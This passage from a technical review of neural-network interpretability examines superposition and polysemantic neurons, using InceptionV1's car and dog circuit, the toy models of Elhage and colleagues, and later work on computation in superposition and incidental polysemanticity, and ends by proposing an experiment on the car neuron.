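| car and *A* | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 |
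| car and *B* | (0.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0 |
| *A* and *B* | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.67 |
| *B* and *C* | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| *A*, *B* and *C* | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.33 |

When only one feature is active, both readouts are exact, so four neurons hold five features. This works because the car readout includes a constant of −0.5, which cancels the 0.5 that a single dog feature adds to the sum. A car adds 1, so 0.5 remains.

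When a car and a dog are in the same place, as when a dog leans out of a car window, the car readout doubles to 2. The dog readout stays correct because its negative weights cancel whatever the car adds. Olah and colleagues write that the network can accurately retrieve the *dog* feature as long as cars and dogs don't co-occur, but in this example it can do so even when they do. Their condition is needed here only to keep the car readout accurate. If the dog readout used the simpler weights (1, 0, 0, 0), without the negative ones, a car would register as half a dog.

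Two dog features together cause a worse error. They give a car readout of 1, exactly what a real car gives, and they also reduce the readout of dog *A* from 1 to 0.67. No choice of weights for a single neuron avoids the false car. Let *v*(*x*) = *w · x* + *b* be the neuron's total before the ReLU. The car's pattern is the average of the pattern for *A* and *B* together and the pattern for *C* and *D* together, so

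$$v(\text{car}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(A+B) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(C+D)$$

If the neuron does not fire for either pair, the two terms on the right are at most zero, and so is the total for the car. Any neuron that responds to the car must therefore respond at least as strongly to one of the pairs. A further layer could distinguish the cases, since a car raises all four activations and a pair raises only two, but it would need extra neurons, and the aim was to save neurons.

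Spreading the car over more neurons makes the error rarer. With *m* dog neurons, each entry of the car's pattern is 1/√*m*, and the readout is 2 ReLU(Σ*x*/√*m* − 0.5). A false reading of 1 then requires √*m* dog features to be active at once, which is two for four neurons and ten for a hundred. With a hundred neurons, up to five active dog features cause no error. This fits Olah's description of many neurons that each contribute a little.

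So the dog features used to represent the car must rarely be active together, and cars and dogs must rarely appear together. A single photograph of a dog may activate several of these features, because its ears, snout and fur are all present at once. This can happen even if each feature is rare overall. Suppose that, at a given position, each of the four features is active in 1% of photographs. If they are active independently, two or more coincide in about 0.06% of photographs. If instead they occur only in photographs of dogs, which make up a tenth of the total, and each is active in 10% of those, each feature's overall rate is still 1%, but two or more coincide in about 0.52% of all photographs, nearly nine times as many. With cars in 1% of photographs, about a third of the positive car readings would then come from dogs.

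The best dog detectors to spread a car detector over would be ones that are never active together. The left- and right-facing head detectors come close, since each inhibits the other's pathway, and detectors for very different breeds might also work. Olah and colleagues don't report how often units 241, 277 and 417 are active at the same position, but anyone could measure this by running the ImageNet photographs through the network.

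## What superposition theory kept, corrected and added in 2022

The car circuit is one example from a network whose features nobody has fully listed, so it can't show whether InceptionV1 has more features than neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Nelson Elhage, Chris Olah and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, instead made up the features themselves, trained very small networks to store them, and examined the weights to see how the networks did it.

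### Word senses and mixed neurons

The idea is older than "Zoom In". The earliest reference that Elhage and colleagues know of is the work of Arora and colleagues on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Arora's group suggested that the embedding of a word with several senses is a sum of vectors, one per sense, so the embedding of "bank" would be roughly a vector for the riverside plus a vector for the lender. They extended this to a large set of "atoms of discourse", of which only a few are present at a time. Gabriel Goh, who also co-wrote "Zoom In", generalised it to other kinds of embedding. Meanwhile, researchers studying single neurons kept finding polysemantic ones. They guessed that the other neurons in the layer make clear which meaning applies, and this guess developed into the superposition hypothesis of 2020.

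Rotating every embedding in a model and rotating the next weights back doesn't change the model's behavior, so the individual entries of an embedding have no special meaning. In a layer with ReLUs, a rotation changes which values the ReLUs set to zero, so the neurons are special directions and features are more likely to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues define superposition as a layer representing more features than it has dimensions, which covers both kinds of layer.

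### Storing more features than dimensions

Their main network receives *n* made-up features. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes them into *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*, and tries to restore them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

The column *W_i* of *W* is the direction that stands for feature *i*, and the network reads the features back along the same directions. Training minimises a squared error in which every feature has an importance *I_i*:

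$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The output for feature *j* adds up the inputs, each multiplied by the overlap *W_j · W_i*, so any overlap between two directions lets one feature leak into the readout of the other. If exactly one feature is active, with the value 1, the loss summed over the possible choices of that feature is

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

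The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and Elhage and colleagues call this gain feature benefit. The second sum is interference. In the same network without the final ReLU, positive and negative overlaps increase the loss equally, and representing more than *m* features never lowers the loss overall. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds no loss, because the ReLU outputs zero. A slightly negative constant *b_j* also removes the effect of small positive overlaps, as the constant of −0.5 did in the example with four dog neurons and one car.

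This works only while features are active one at a time. With 20 features that are each active on 1% of inputs, exactly one is active on 16.5% of inputs, and two or more on 1.7%. If each were active on half of inputs, they would interfere on almost every input.

The trained networks behaved accordingly. With five features of different importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data gave the two most important features a dimension each and ignored the rest. A network trained at 80% sparsity stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and one trained at 90% stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. In a larger version with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began sharing dimensions at lower sparsity than the most important ones.

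### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension, so *W* is a pair of numbers. The first feature has importance 1 and the second, "extra" feature has importance *I*. Elhage and colleagues compare three choices of weights, which drop the extra feature, drop the first one, or store both with opposite signs. Each feature is active on a share *p* = 1 − *S* of inputs, and the average losses are easy to work out when the constants are zero.

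| Weights | What goes wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | the extra feature is always lost | *Ip*/3 |
| [0, 1] | the first feature is always lost | *p*/3 |
| [1, −1] | errors only when both are active | (1 + *I*)*p*²/6 |

Dropping a feature adds loss whenever that feature is active, so the loss grows with *p*, the probability that it is active, while sharing adds loss only when both features are active, so the loss grows with *p*². Sharing therefore gives the lowest loss when features are rare enough. For an extra feature less important than the first, with relative importance *I*, sharing is better than dropping when *p* < 2*I*/(1 + *I*). If the extra feature is a tenth as important, the network should store it only when the features are active on less than about 18% of inputs.

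At the threshold, the best weights jump directly from [1, 0] to [1, −1]. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and also found abrupt boundaries between the three outcomes.

Some of the sharpness comes from comparing only three fixed choices of weights. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, solved the case exactly without the constants and found that the best weights sometimes change gradually from one arrangement towards another. He also found a fourth solution, for features that are both important and often active, in which both weights are about 0.71 and each output is the average of the two inputs. When the features are equally important, its loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4, which is lower than the loss of the weights [1, −1] when *p* exceeds 4/7. Redwood Research, an AI safety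 organisation that replicated several of the experiments, reported that the map of outcomes looks quite different with activation functions other than ReLU.

With the weights [1, −1], the two outputs are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). The left- and right-facing dog heads compete in the same way when each inhibits the other at full strength, but the dog-head circuit doesn't save a dimension because it keeps separate neurons for the two directions.

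### Which features share

To say how much room a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality, where *Ŵ_i* is *W_i* rescaled to length 1:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator counts how many features share its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has *D* = 1, each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each corner of a regular pentagon has 2/5. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at a few such fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape. Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that this geometry is partly specific to their model. They also noticed that the dimensionalities add up to roughly the number of dimensions when the packing is efficient. In the example with four dog neurons,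 the car has a dimensionality of 0.5 and each dog feature 0.8, a total of 3.7 out of 4, so that hand-made arrangement is slightly inefficient.

In another set of experiments, some features always appeared together and others never did. When there were two pairs of anticorrelated features and two dimensions, training put the two features in each pair in opposite directions along a shared dimension. Features that always appeared together got perpendicular directions, or neighbouring ones if there were too few dimensions. When there were two sets of ten co-occurring features and only ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal to each other and overlapped with features in the other set.

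For InceptionV1 this suggests that features for ears, snouts and fur should not overlap with one another, and that a car feature should overlap with dog features rather than with features for roads or other things that often appear beside cars. The car circuit fits, but it is only one circuit, and a network with about a hundred dog categories probably has many dog neurons, so the overlap could be chance.

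The comparison is also imperfect because *h* can be negative in this model, as in an embedding, while the neurons of InceptionV1 can't go below zero. Two features therefore can't have opposite patterns of activation in InceptionV1. To address this, Elhage and colleagues trained a second model with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. When each feature was active on at least half of the inputs, every neuron held one feature. Between 20% and 50%, three neurons still held one feature each, and the other two together held three more in a kind of binary code. Below about 4%, each feature corresponded to a different pair of neurons, and the ten features used all ten possible pairs.

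The paper acknowledges a flaw in this second model. The model only has to copy its input, which a ReLU doesn't help with, and training tends to produce solutions that don't use the ReLU where that is possible. Neurons in InceptionV1 do use their ReLUs, so a fair test needs a task that can't be done without one.

### Many absolute values in shared neurons

The task they chose was the absolute value. The features now range from −1 to 1, and the network has to output |*x_i*| for each:

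$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x), \qquad y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h + b)$$

With three features and six neurons, training gave each feature its own pair of neurons. One computes ReLU(*x*), the other computes ReLU(−*x*), and the output adds the two. Elhage and colleagues do not make the connection, but each sum has the form of a union over cases, like the one that joins filters of opposite polarity in conv2d1.

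Next they gave the network 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values without sharing neurons. Feature importance fell off as 0.8 to the power *i*, so the first 20 features had 98.8% of the total. What the neurons represented depended on how often each feature was active.

| Inputs on which each feature is active | Neurons |
|---|---|
| 100% and 30% | each holds a single feature |
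| 10% | a few are slightly polysemantic |
| 3% | a small number are highly polysemantic and hold unimportant features |
| 1% and 0.3% | more are polysemantic, and they hold more features each |
| 0.1% | all are highly polysemantic |

When features are very sparse, the network computes many small unions using shared neurons. One hidden neuron can respond to positive values of one feature and negative values of another, and the output weights combine the two cases of each feature. "Zoom In" presented union over cases and superposition as separate patterns in separate circuits, but this network has both in the same weights.

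In between, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and a few secondary features with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from the primary feature, and its weak activations would come from a mixture of features. A dog detector with a small share of the car feature should behave this way.

Elhage and colleagues analyzed a network whose neurons were only lightly shared between features and found what they call asymmetric superposition. Suppose one neuron responds to the positive side of feature *a* and the negative side of feature *b*. If it computes ReLU(*a* − *b*) and passes the result to both outputs with weight 1, each feature produces a false reading of the other that is as large as itself. The trained network instead used input weights like [2, −1/2] and output weights like [1/2, 2], with a second neuron that inhibits the output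 for *b* whenever *a* is positive. For example, the second neuron could compute ReLU(*a*) and connect to the output for *b* with an illustrative weight of −4.

| Input (*a*, *b*) | Correct output | First neuron alone | Both neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 4) | (1, 0) |
| (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0.25, 1) | (0.25, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1.25, 5) | (1.25, 1) |

The unequal weights reduce the leak from *b* into *a* to a quarter and increase the leak in the other direction to 4, which the second neuron then cancels. The arrangement fails when *a* and *b* are both 1. The neuron for the positive side of *b* adds 1 to *b*'s output, but the other two neurons together subtract 1, so *b*'s output is zero. This is rare if the features are sparse. Two neurons could serve these two sides separately without any leak, so the motif saves space only if one of its neurons also does something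 else.

It is harder to say how much computing the shared neurons do. The evidence from the 100-feature experiment is limited to which features each neuron holds. Elhage and colleagues note that comparing losses can't measure the benefit, because changing the sparsity changes the task.

### The 2020 and 2022 accounts side by side

Olah is an author of both accounts, and the later one keeps the core of the earlier.

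| Question | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Why share neurons? | to save them for more important tasks | the same; a small network imitates a larger, sparser one |
| When is it safe? | when the features don't co-occur | when features are sparse; anticorrelated ones share most readily |
| What makes room? | almost-orthogonal directions | the same, plus a ReLU that filters out small errors |
| How many features fit? | exponentially many directions | a number proportional to the dimensions, at fixed sparsity |
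| Which features share? | not specified beyond "more important tasks" | the least important ones first |
| How does sharing start? | not addressed | often abruptly, as sparsity or importance passes a threshold |
| What can shared neurons do? | store a feature for later retrieval | store it and compute simple functions of it |

Sparsity is the biggest correction. "Zoom In" requires only that cars and dogs not appear together. If every feature is rare, most pairs of features rarely occur together even when they are independent, so a car feature could share with almost any other. In the two-feature case, independent features share below the threshold, and anticorrelation only makes sharing less harmful. Dog features are not independent, though, so their low overall rates understate how often they occur together.

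The correction about capacity comes from compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that deals with recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few measurements. To recover a list of *n* numbers of which at most *k* are non-zero, one needs a number of measurements *m* of at least some constant times *k* log(*n*/*k*). If *k* stays fixed, *n* can grow exponentially with *m*, as the 2020 footnote suggests. But if every feature is active on a share *p* of inputs, then *k* is about *pn*, and adding features also adds to the number that are active at once. The bound becomes

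$$m \;\ge\; C\, n\, p \log(1/p)$$

for some constant *C*, so at a fixed *p* the number of features can only grow in proportion to the dimensions. Making all features ten times rarer, from 1% to 0.1% of inputs, raises the limit on features per dimension 6.7 times.

The bound is only a guide, because the proof assumes that the network recovers every sufficiently sparse input almost exactly, while the toy networks ignore features that aren't worth representing. The proof also assumes that *p* is the same for all features. In a real network each additional feature may be rarer than the last, in which case capacity could grow faster than linearly. Elhage and colleagues list how quickly features become rarer in a trained network as an open question.

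The meaning of "superposition" changed too. In 2020, it meant spreading one feature over several neurons. The 2022 paper points out that a code can spread every feature over every neuron and still have no superposition, as long as the feature directions are orthogonal, which is possible only if there are no more features than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, therefore defines superposition by feature directions. The car circuit shows superposition in the 2020 sense. Whether it also does in the 2022 sense depends on how many features mixed4d holds, which nobody has counted.

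McGrath, Redwood, researchers at OpenAI and several independent researchers have reproduced the toy models' basic results. The 2022 paper's evidence that the models also describe real networks is mostly that the two are consistent. Real layers often mix pure and polysemantic neurons, as the toy networks do. Elhage and colleagues attribute the growing share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1's later layers to sparsity, since floppy ears are rarer than edges. But the theory was built to explain polysemantic neurons, so predicting them is a weak test of it. Measuring how rare each layer's features are would be a stronger test.

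Sparsity also doesn't explain why the car has a pure neuron in mixed4c but no reported one in mixed4d. A remark that Elhage and colleagues make about brains may explain it. They write that neurons are the units that carry out nonlinear steps, so a dedicated neuron suits a feature that needs such a step. In mixed4c the network has to work out whether windows, wheels and bodywork add up to a car, and a neuron with its own ReLU is suited to that. If Olah is right that the network only stores the car in mixed4d, any combination of neurons will do there. However, a dedicated neuron isn't always necessary for a nonlinear step, because in the absolute-value experiment sufficiently sparse features went through one in shared neurons.

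### Computing with shared neurons since 2022

Most theoretical work since then has concerned computation in superposition, which the 2022 paper demonstrated in a single task. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni and colleagues study a layer that has to compute the AND of every pair of *m* on-or-off features, only a few of which are on at a time. For 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. They construct a layer that computes all the pairs to within a small error. The number of neurons it needs grows roughly as *m* to the power 2/3, which is 100 for 1,000 features before constants and logarithmic factors. The construction works even if the inputs are themselves in superposition. With extra layers that correct errors, a deep network of width *d* can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about *d* to the power 1.5.

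*Circuits in Superposition* (2024), a post from the research group Apollo Research, moves from single logic gates to whole networks. It argues that the number of small networks that can be packed into a large one depends on how many weights they have in total, rather than how many neurons. Counting neurons, a layer 1,000 neurons wide has room for 100 separate layers of ten neurons. Counting weights, the limit is 10,000, because the large layer has a million weights and each small layer has a hundred. The dog-head circuit could in principle be one such small network, with its left and right pathways spread over neurons that also serve other circuits.

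In *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq correct a mistake in the first version of the argument. They report that errors in the original construction grow too much from layer to layer, and they present a modified construction that avoids this. The problem is relevant to a network as deep as InceptionV1, where interference that is harmless in one layer feeds into the next.

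These theoretical designs don't show that training finds anything similar. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies the pairwise AND problem in a small model with one ReLU layer and a linear readout. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trains a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. When trained on the usual squared error, the network doesn't learn a solution that handles all 100 features, but when trained on the fourth power of the error, it appears to. The fourth power gives large errors much more weight. One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1 under the squared error, and as much as 10,000 under the fourth power. A network that drops features makes a few large errors, while one that shares neurons makes many small ones. In the trained network, each feature was assigned a small set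 of neurons, a more elaborate version of the pairs in the 2022 model with ten features.

The same 2026 paper says that representation in superposition is fairly well understood but computation in superposition is not, with few known examples of the latter that arise through training. The review cited above reports a result by Garg and colleagues that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to read back every combination of them. The compressed-sensing bound, which allows more powerful methods, grows almost in proportion to that number. A neuron in the next layer of InceptionV1 starts with a linear readout and has only one ReLU to reduce the interference. If a mixed4e neuron recovers the car from mixed4d's dog detectors, the number of features active at the same position may therefore matter more than the number the layer stores.

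## The case that mixed neurons form without any need to save space

The explanations so far assume that neurons take on several features because a layer has more features than neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, argue that a neuron can become polysemantic even in a layer with room for every feature. Training starts from random weights, so two unrelated features may by chance start with their largest weights on the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the overlap. They call this incidental polysemanticity and present it as a second cause that can act alongside a shortage of neurons. If it is common, a mixed neuron doesn't by itself show that its layer is short of space, and the dog detectors in mixed4d might respond to cars only because of their initial weights.

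### How a chance overlap survives training

The group's preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes a network much like the main one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network stores *n* features in *m* hidden neurons and reconstructs them with the same weights and a final ReLU, but it has at least as many neurons as features. Each input has exactly one active feature, with value 1, and the training loss includes a penalty of strength λ on the absolute values of the hidden activations.

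Let *W_i* be the vector of weights from feature *i* to the hidden neurons. When feature *i* is active, the output for feature *j* is ReLU(*W_i · W_j*), so the network makes no errors if each vector has length 1 and no two have a positive dot product. Giving each feature its own neuron achieves this. So does putting two features on one neuron with weights 1 and −1, because the final ReLU removes the negative value each produces for the other.

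At the start, each feature has small random weights to all the neurons. Leaving aside constant factors and the overlap between features, a positive weight *w* of feature *i* changes during training at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = (1 - \|W_i\|^2)\,w - \lambda$$

The first term is proportional to the weight, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Weights therefore grow if they are above λ/(1 − ‖*W_i*‖²) and shrink if they are below it. If λ = 0.01 and ‖*W_i*‖² = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.02 and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. As the list approaches length 1, the threshold rises and more weights shrink to zero until only one remains, usually the one that was largest at the start.

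Two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/*m*. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature causes a false reading of the other, and training pushes the weights down until at least one of the features loses the neuron. If they have opposite signs, there is no error and both features keep it. There are about *n*²/2 pairs of features, and half of the overlaps have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about *n*²/(4*m*).

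The group trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of polysemantic neurons followed this formula fairly closely. The formula gives about 64 in the narrowest network and about 4 in the widest. Removing them by widening the network takes many more neurons, since the expected number falls to one only at *n*²/4 neurons, or 16,384 for these 256 features. The group also proposes a remedy that needs fewer extra neurons. They would duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve its outgoing weights, add a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and train a little longer, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature.

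InceptionV1 can't share neurons in exactly this way, because its activations are never negative. *Incidental polysemanticity* also describes a possibility closer to cars and dogs, though it only sketches it. Two features that never occur in the same context could share a neuron, because the context shows which one is present.

The training inputs never contained two features at once. A commenter predicted that the mixing would largely disappear if features were often active together. The group replied that unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that someone should measure the effect. If two features share a neuron with weights 1 and −1, they cancel when both are active, and the network loses both. Training may still not separate them. Moving one feature onto a spare neuron with a small weight *w* improves its readout in proportion to *w*² but adds λ*w* to the penalty, and for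 small *w* the added penalty outweighs the improvement. The network can therefore stay stuck with a shared neuron that makes it worse. This depends on the penalty, which, as the group acknowledges, researchers seldom use in ordinary training. Neural noise is another cause, according to the 2024 paper.

### Purer neurons at the same loss

Other evidence comes from networks trained without such a penalty. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 synthetic features, each active on one input in 64, into 64 numbers using fixed random weights. They then trained a network with one layer of ReLU neurons to recover all 512. They counted a neuron as pure if more than 99.9% of its total response to the 512 features, presented one at a time, came from a single feature.

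Networks with 1,024 neurons, two for every feature, reached the same loss when trained at different learning rates, but had very different numbers of pure neurons. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. At the highest rate, 503 features had one pure neuron each and another five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features, even though there were more than enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

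The pure neurons had negative constants, which keep a neuron at zero when unrelated features interfere only slightly. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting every constant at about −1. At first no neuron activated and nothing could train, so they let the constants decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond, and turned the decay off for the second half of training.

| Change | Effect on the neurons | Effect on the loss |
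|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, 1,024 neurons | many more pure neurons | no noticeable change |
| Constants start at about −1 | many more pure neurons, even at low learning rates | none with 16 to 128 neurons; slightly higher with 256 to 512; lower above 512 |
| Penalty on activations | similar purity at the best setting | slightly higher than with negative constants |
| More neurons | more pure neurons | falls until there is about one neuron per feature, then levels off |

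More neurons also require more computation. The researchers tried to reduce it by leaving out connections, but leaving out even a modest number raised the loss considerably.

In a second task, where networks had to output the absolute value of each feature, the purer networks had a lower loss, yet some training runs still ended in mixed solutions. This is the clearest support in the paper for treating mixing as an accident of training. Jermyn and colleagues, however, weakly hold that mixed neurons let a network compensate for having too few neurons, and the slightly higher loss of the purer networks with 256 to 512 neurons is consistent with that.

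Even the purest networks kept about 65 highly polysemantic neurons, roughly as many as the 64 input dimensions. Together these neurons compute a linear function that adjusts the output's confidence. A neuron can therefore respond to many features because its function involves them all, rather than to save space or by accident.

One weakness of the comparison with InceptionV1 is that these neurons receive features that are already mixed, with 512 features represented in 64 numbers, while mixed4d receives the car feature from a pure neuron.

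### When sharing lowers the loss

The strongest reply from the other side is in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), which predicts which features should share dimensions. It defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it receives, the same quantity as the dimensionality in *Toy Models of Superposition*. At the lowest loss, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares. A feature gets a whole dimension to itself if more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than that amount, and it gets none if even the first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less.

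They worked this out exactly for a network that has to compute Σ *v_i x_i*², where *v_i* is the importance of feature *i*, with fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features. The result depends on the kurtosis κ, the average of *x*⁴ when a feature has mean 0 and variance 1, which is high when the feature is usually zero and occasionally large. Feature *i* shares dimensions if

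$$\frac{2\tau}{\kappa - 1} < v_i < \tau$$

where τ is the importance at which a feature earns a dimension of its own. When κ is 3 or less, no feature shares.

If a feature is active with probability *p*, and its values when active are spread evenly between a negative and a positive limit, then κ = 9/(5*p*), so sharing requires *p* < 0.6. At *p* = 0.1, features share if their importance is between 12% and 100% of τ. At *p* = 0.01, the lower limit drops to about 1%. A car feature of middling importance in a layer full of more important dog features would be an obvious candidate for sharing.

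The capacity theory of Scherlis and colleagues describes the best arrangement of weights but doesn't show that training finds it. If a layer has at least as many neurons as features, there is enough capacity to give each feature a whole dimension. The paired features in *Incidental polysemanticity* have a capacity of only half each, even though some neurons are unused. This sharing does no harm because the paired features never occur together, so the result doesn't contradict the theory. One layer could contain both neurons that are mixed to save space and neurons that are mixed without that need.

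Scherlis and colleagues also set aside neurons that look mixed only because the feature directions are perpendicular to each other but at an angle to the neurons. That explanation can't apply to mixed4d. Activations there are never negative, so a car feature and a dog feature that both activate unit 277 can't be perpendicular.

### Was the car mixture deliberate?

Olah and colleagues call the mixing "in some sense, deliberate" because InceptionV1 had a pure car neuron "and then mixed it up with other features". But "then" refers to the order of the layers, and training updates all the layers at the same time.

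At the start of training, unit 447, the future car neuron, already has random connections to the neurons that will become dog detectors. Suppose that one of these, unit 277 of mixed4d, happens to start with a positive weight from unit 447 and later learns to detect dogs from other inputs. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the neuron it comes from, so photographs without anything car-like don't change this weight. Photographs of cars change it only if unit 277 is active on them and its activity affects the error. The chance weight could therefore last for a long time, and later layers, which train alongside, might even come to use it. The car signal in the dog detectors would then be useful to the network, but it would have arisen without any need to save a neuron.

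The architecture is another cause of mixed neurons. In Szegedy and colleagues' published design, the 3×3 branch of mixed4d first reduces its 512 input channels to 144, and the 5×5 branch reduces them to 32. If the units are numbered in the order of the branches, 241 and 277 belong to the 3×3 branch and 417 to the 5×5 branch. All 64 neurons of the 5×5 branch take input from the same 32 channels. If the car neuron and a dog neuron both feed one of those channels, any unit that detects dogs through that channel also responds somewhat to cars, unless its weights from other channels cancel the effect. This can happen even though the car neuron in mixed4c is pure, because the mixing happens in the reduction, after mixed4c.

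Two facts suggest that the mixing is not an accident. In the mechanism that Lecomte and colleagues describe, each feature ends up on a single neuron that another feature may share, but the car feature is spread over several neurons. Many training procedures also include weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight, so a large weight with no use would not last. The missing comparison between the weights from unit 447 and those from dog detectors would therefore be informative here too.

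### What each account predicts

The two explanations lead to different expectations about networks that nobody has yet compared in the published car circuit.

| Test | If sharing saves neurons | If sharing is an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from new random weights | the car again shares with similar partners | the partners vary with the starting weights |
| Widen the layer | sharing largely ends at about one neuron per feature | sharing declines gradually and continues well beyond that |
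| Separate the car from the dogs at the same width, then retrain | the loss rises | the loss stays the same or falls |
| Measure how often the partners are active with cars | rarely | also rarely, if training removes harmful overlaps |

The last test does the least to distinguish the accounts. In the toy model, training already breaks up the chance overlaps that cause errors, so those that remain would look well chosen even though they arose by chance. For the same reason, finding similar partners in retrained networks would not show which account is right. Dog detectors are also probably common enough to turn up often by chance. A fair test would compare the share of dog detectors among the car's partners with their share of the whole layer.

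Some evidence about shared partners comes from language models. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong et al. (2026) found patterns of interference common to two small models and used them to design interventions that also changed the behavior of larger ones, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They conclude that polysemanticity is not purely random. Their work doesn't cover image classifiers, where a different kind of data determines which features occur together.

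Wider layers should reduce mixing under either account, so only the rate of decline can distinguish them. When a layer has twice as many neurons as features, the formula *n*²/(4*m*) still predicts that about 6% of its neurons are shared. Applying the formula to mixed4d requires knowing how many features that layer has.

### What researchers have measured in InceptionV1

Bozoukov studied the relevant layers with sparse autoencoders that had 16 directions for each neuron, or 8,448 for mixed4d, and trained each one on about a billion activation vectors. To save computation, Bozoukov used only the ten positions with the strongest activations in each photograph, since most other positions show background.

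The autoencoders found many animal features. In mixed4b and mixed4c, the directions concentrated in the 5×5 branch often responded to animals facing one way or standing on one side of the picture. In mixed4d and mixed4e, they responded to particular kinds of dog. Bozoukov also traced a circuit in which features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b lead to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, a union over cases between learned directions. That feature leads to three in mixed4d, one for fluffy white dogs and two for dog legs. Bozoukov found these links by deleting the activation that best matched a feature, finding the activation in the next layer that changed most, and matching that to a feature there, which is less direct than reading the weights.

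In mixed4d, about 40 to 60% of a typical animal-part feature lay on neurons in the 5×5 branch, which has only 64 of the layer's 528 neurons (12%). This concentration suggests that those neurons are crowded, which is when sharing saves space. But a 5×5 window may suit animal parts better, and Bozoukov assumes that superposition causes mixed neurons and doesn't test this. The paper doesn't mention cars, and it examines a single trained network without varying its width or starting weights.

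None of these studies tests the car circuit. The toy networks show that mixed neurons can form without a shortage of neurons, and the autoencoders show what the features in mixed4d look like, but neither explains why unit 447 feeds dog detectors.

### An experiment on the car neuron

The test has to let later layers adapt to the deletion of the car's weights before the loss is measured. Those layers have adapted to the mixture, so the loss could rise at first even if the mixture began as an accident.

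One could make three variants of the trained network, each with the contribution of unit 447 to the dog detectors of mixed4d fixed at zero. The first variant has no other change. The second replaces one neuron in the 1×1 branch with an exact copy of unit 447, so the layer still has 528 neurons. For a fair test, the experimenter should try replacing several of the least useful neurons and keep the best result. The third adds the copy as a 529th neuron. The layers after mixed4d then train for the same number of steps in all three variants and in an unchanged network. One feature hardly affects the average over 1,000 categories, so the experimenter should measure the loss on photographs of vehicles as well as overall. Wheels and windows can also reach mixed4d on their own, so the experimenter must check that the dog detectors no longer respond to cars.

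If the first variant does as well as the unchanged network, the network doesn't need the car signal in its dog detectors. If the first does worse but the second matches the unchanged network, the network uses the signal, but sharing neurons doesn't save any. If the first two do worse but the third matches the unchanged network, sharing has saved a neuron, as Olah and colleagues supposed.

The second variant applies the idea behind the superposition benefit to a single feature. The superposition benefit, a measure in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, compares reconstruction with the best result from perpendicular directions at the same width. That measure needs a full list of features, which nobody has for mixed4d, while this experiment needs only the car feature. Repeating it on networks trained from different random weights would also show whether the car feature ends up on dog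 detectors every time.

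## Telling an invariant neuron from a polysemantic one

The car experiment takes for granted that cars and dogs are two features, so that a neuron responding to both is mixed. For some neurons, that is the point in dispute. Take a neuron that computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b)$$

with two positive weights. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ detect left- and right-facing dog heads, Olah and colleagues call the neuron invariant. If they detect dogs and cars, it is polysemantic. The weights could be the same in both cases. The neurons differ only in what their inputs respond to and in what later layers do with the sum.

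### The 2020 definitions

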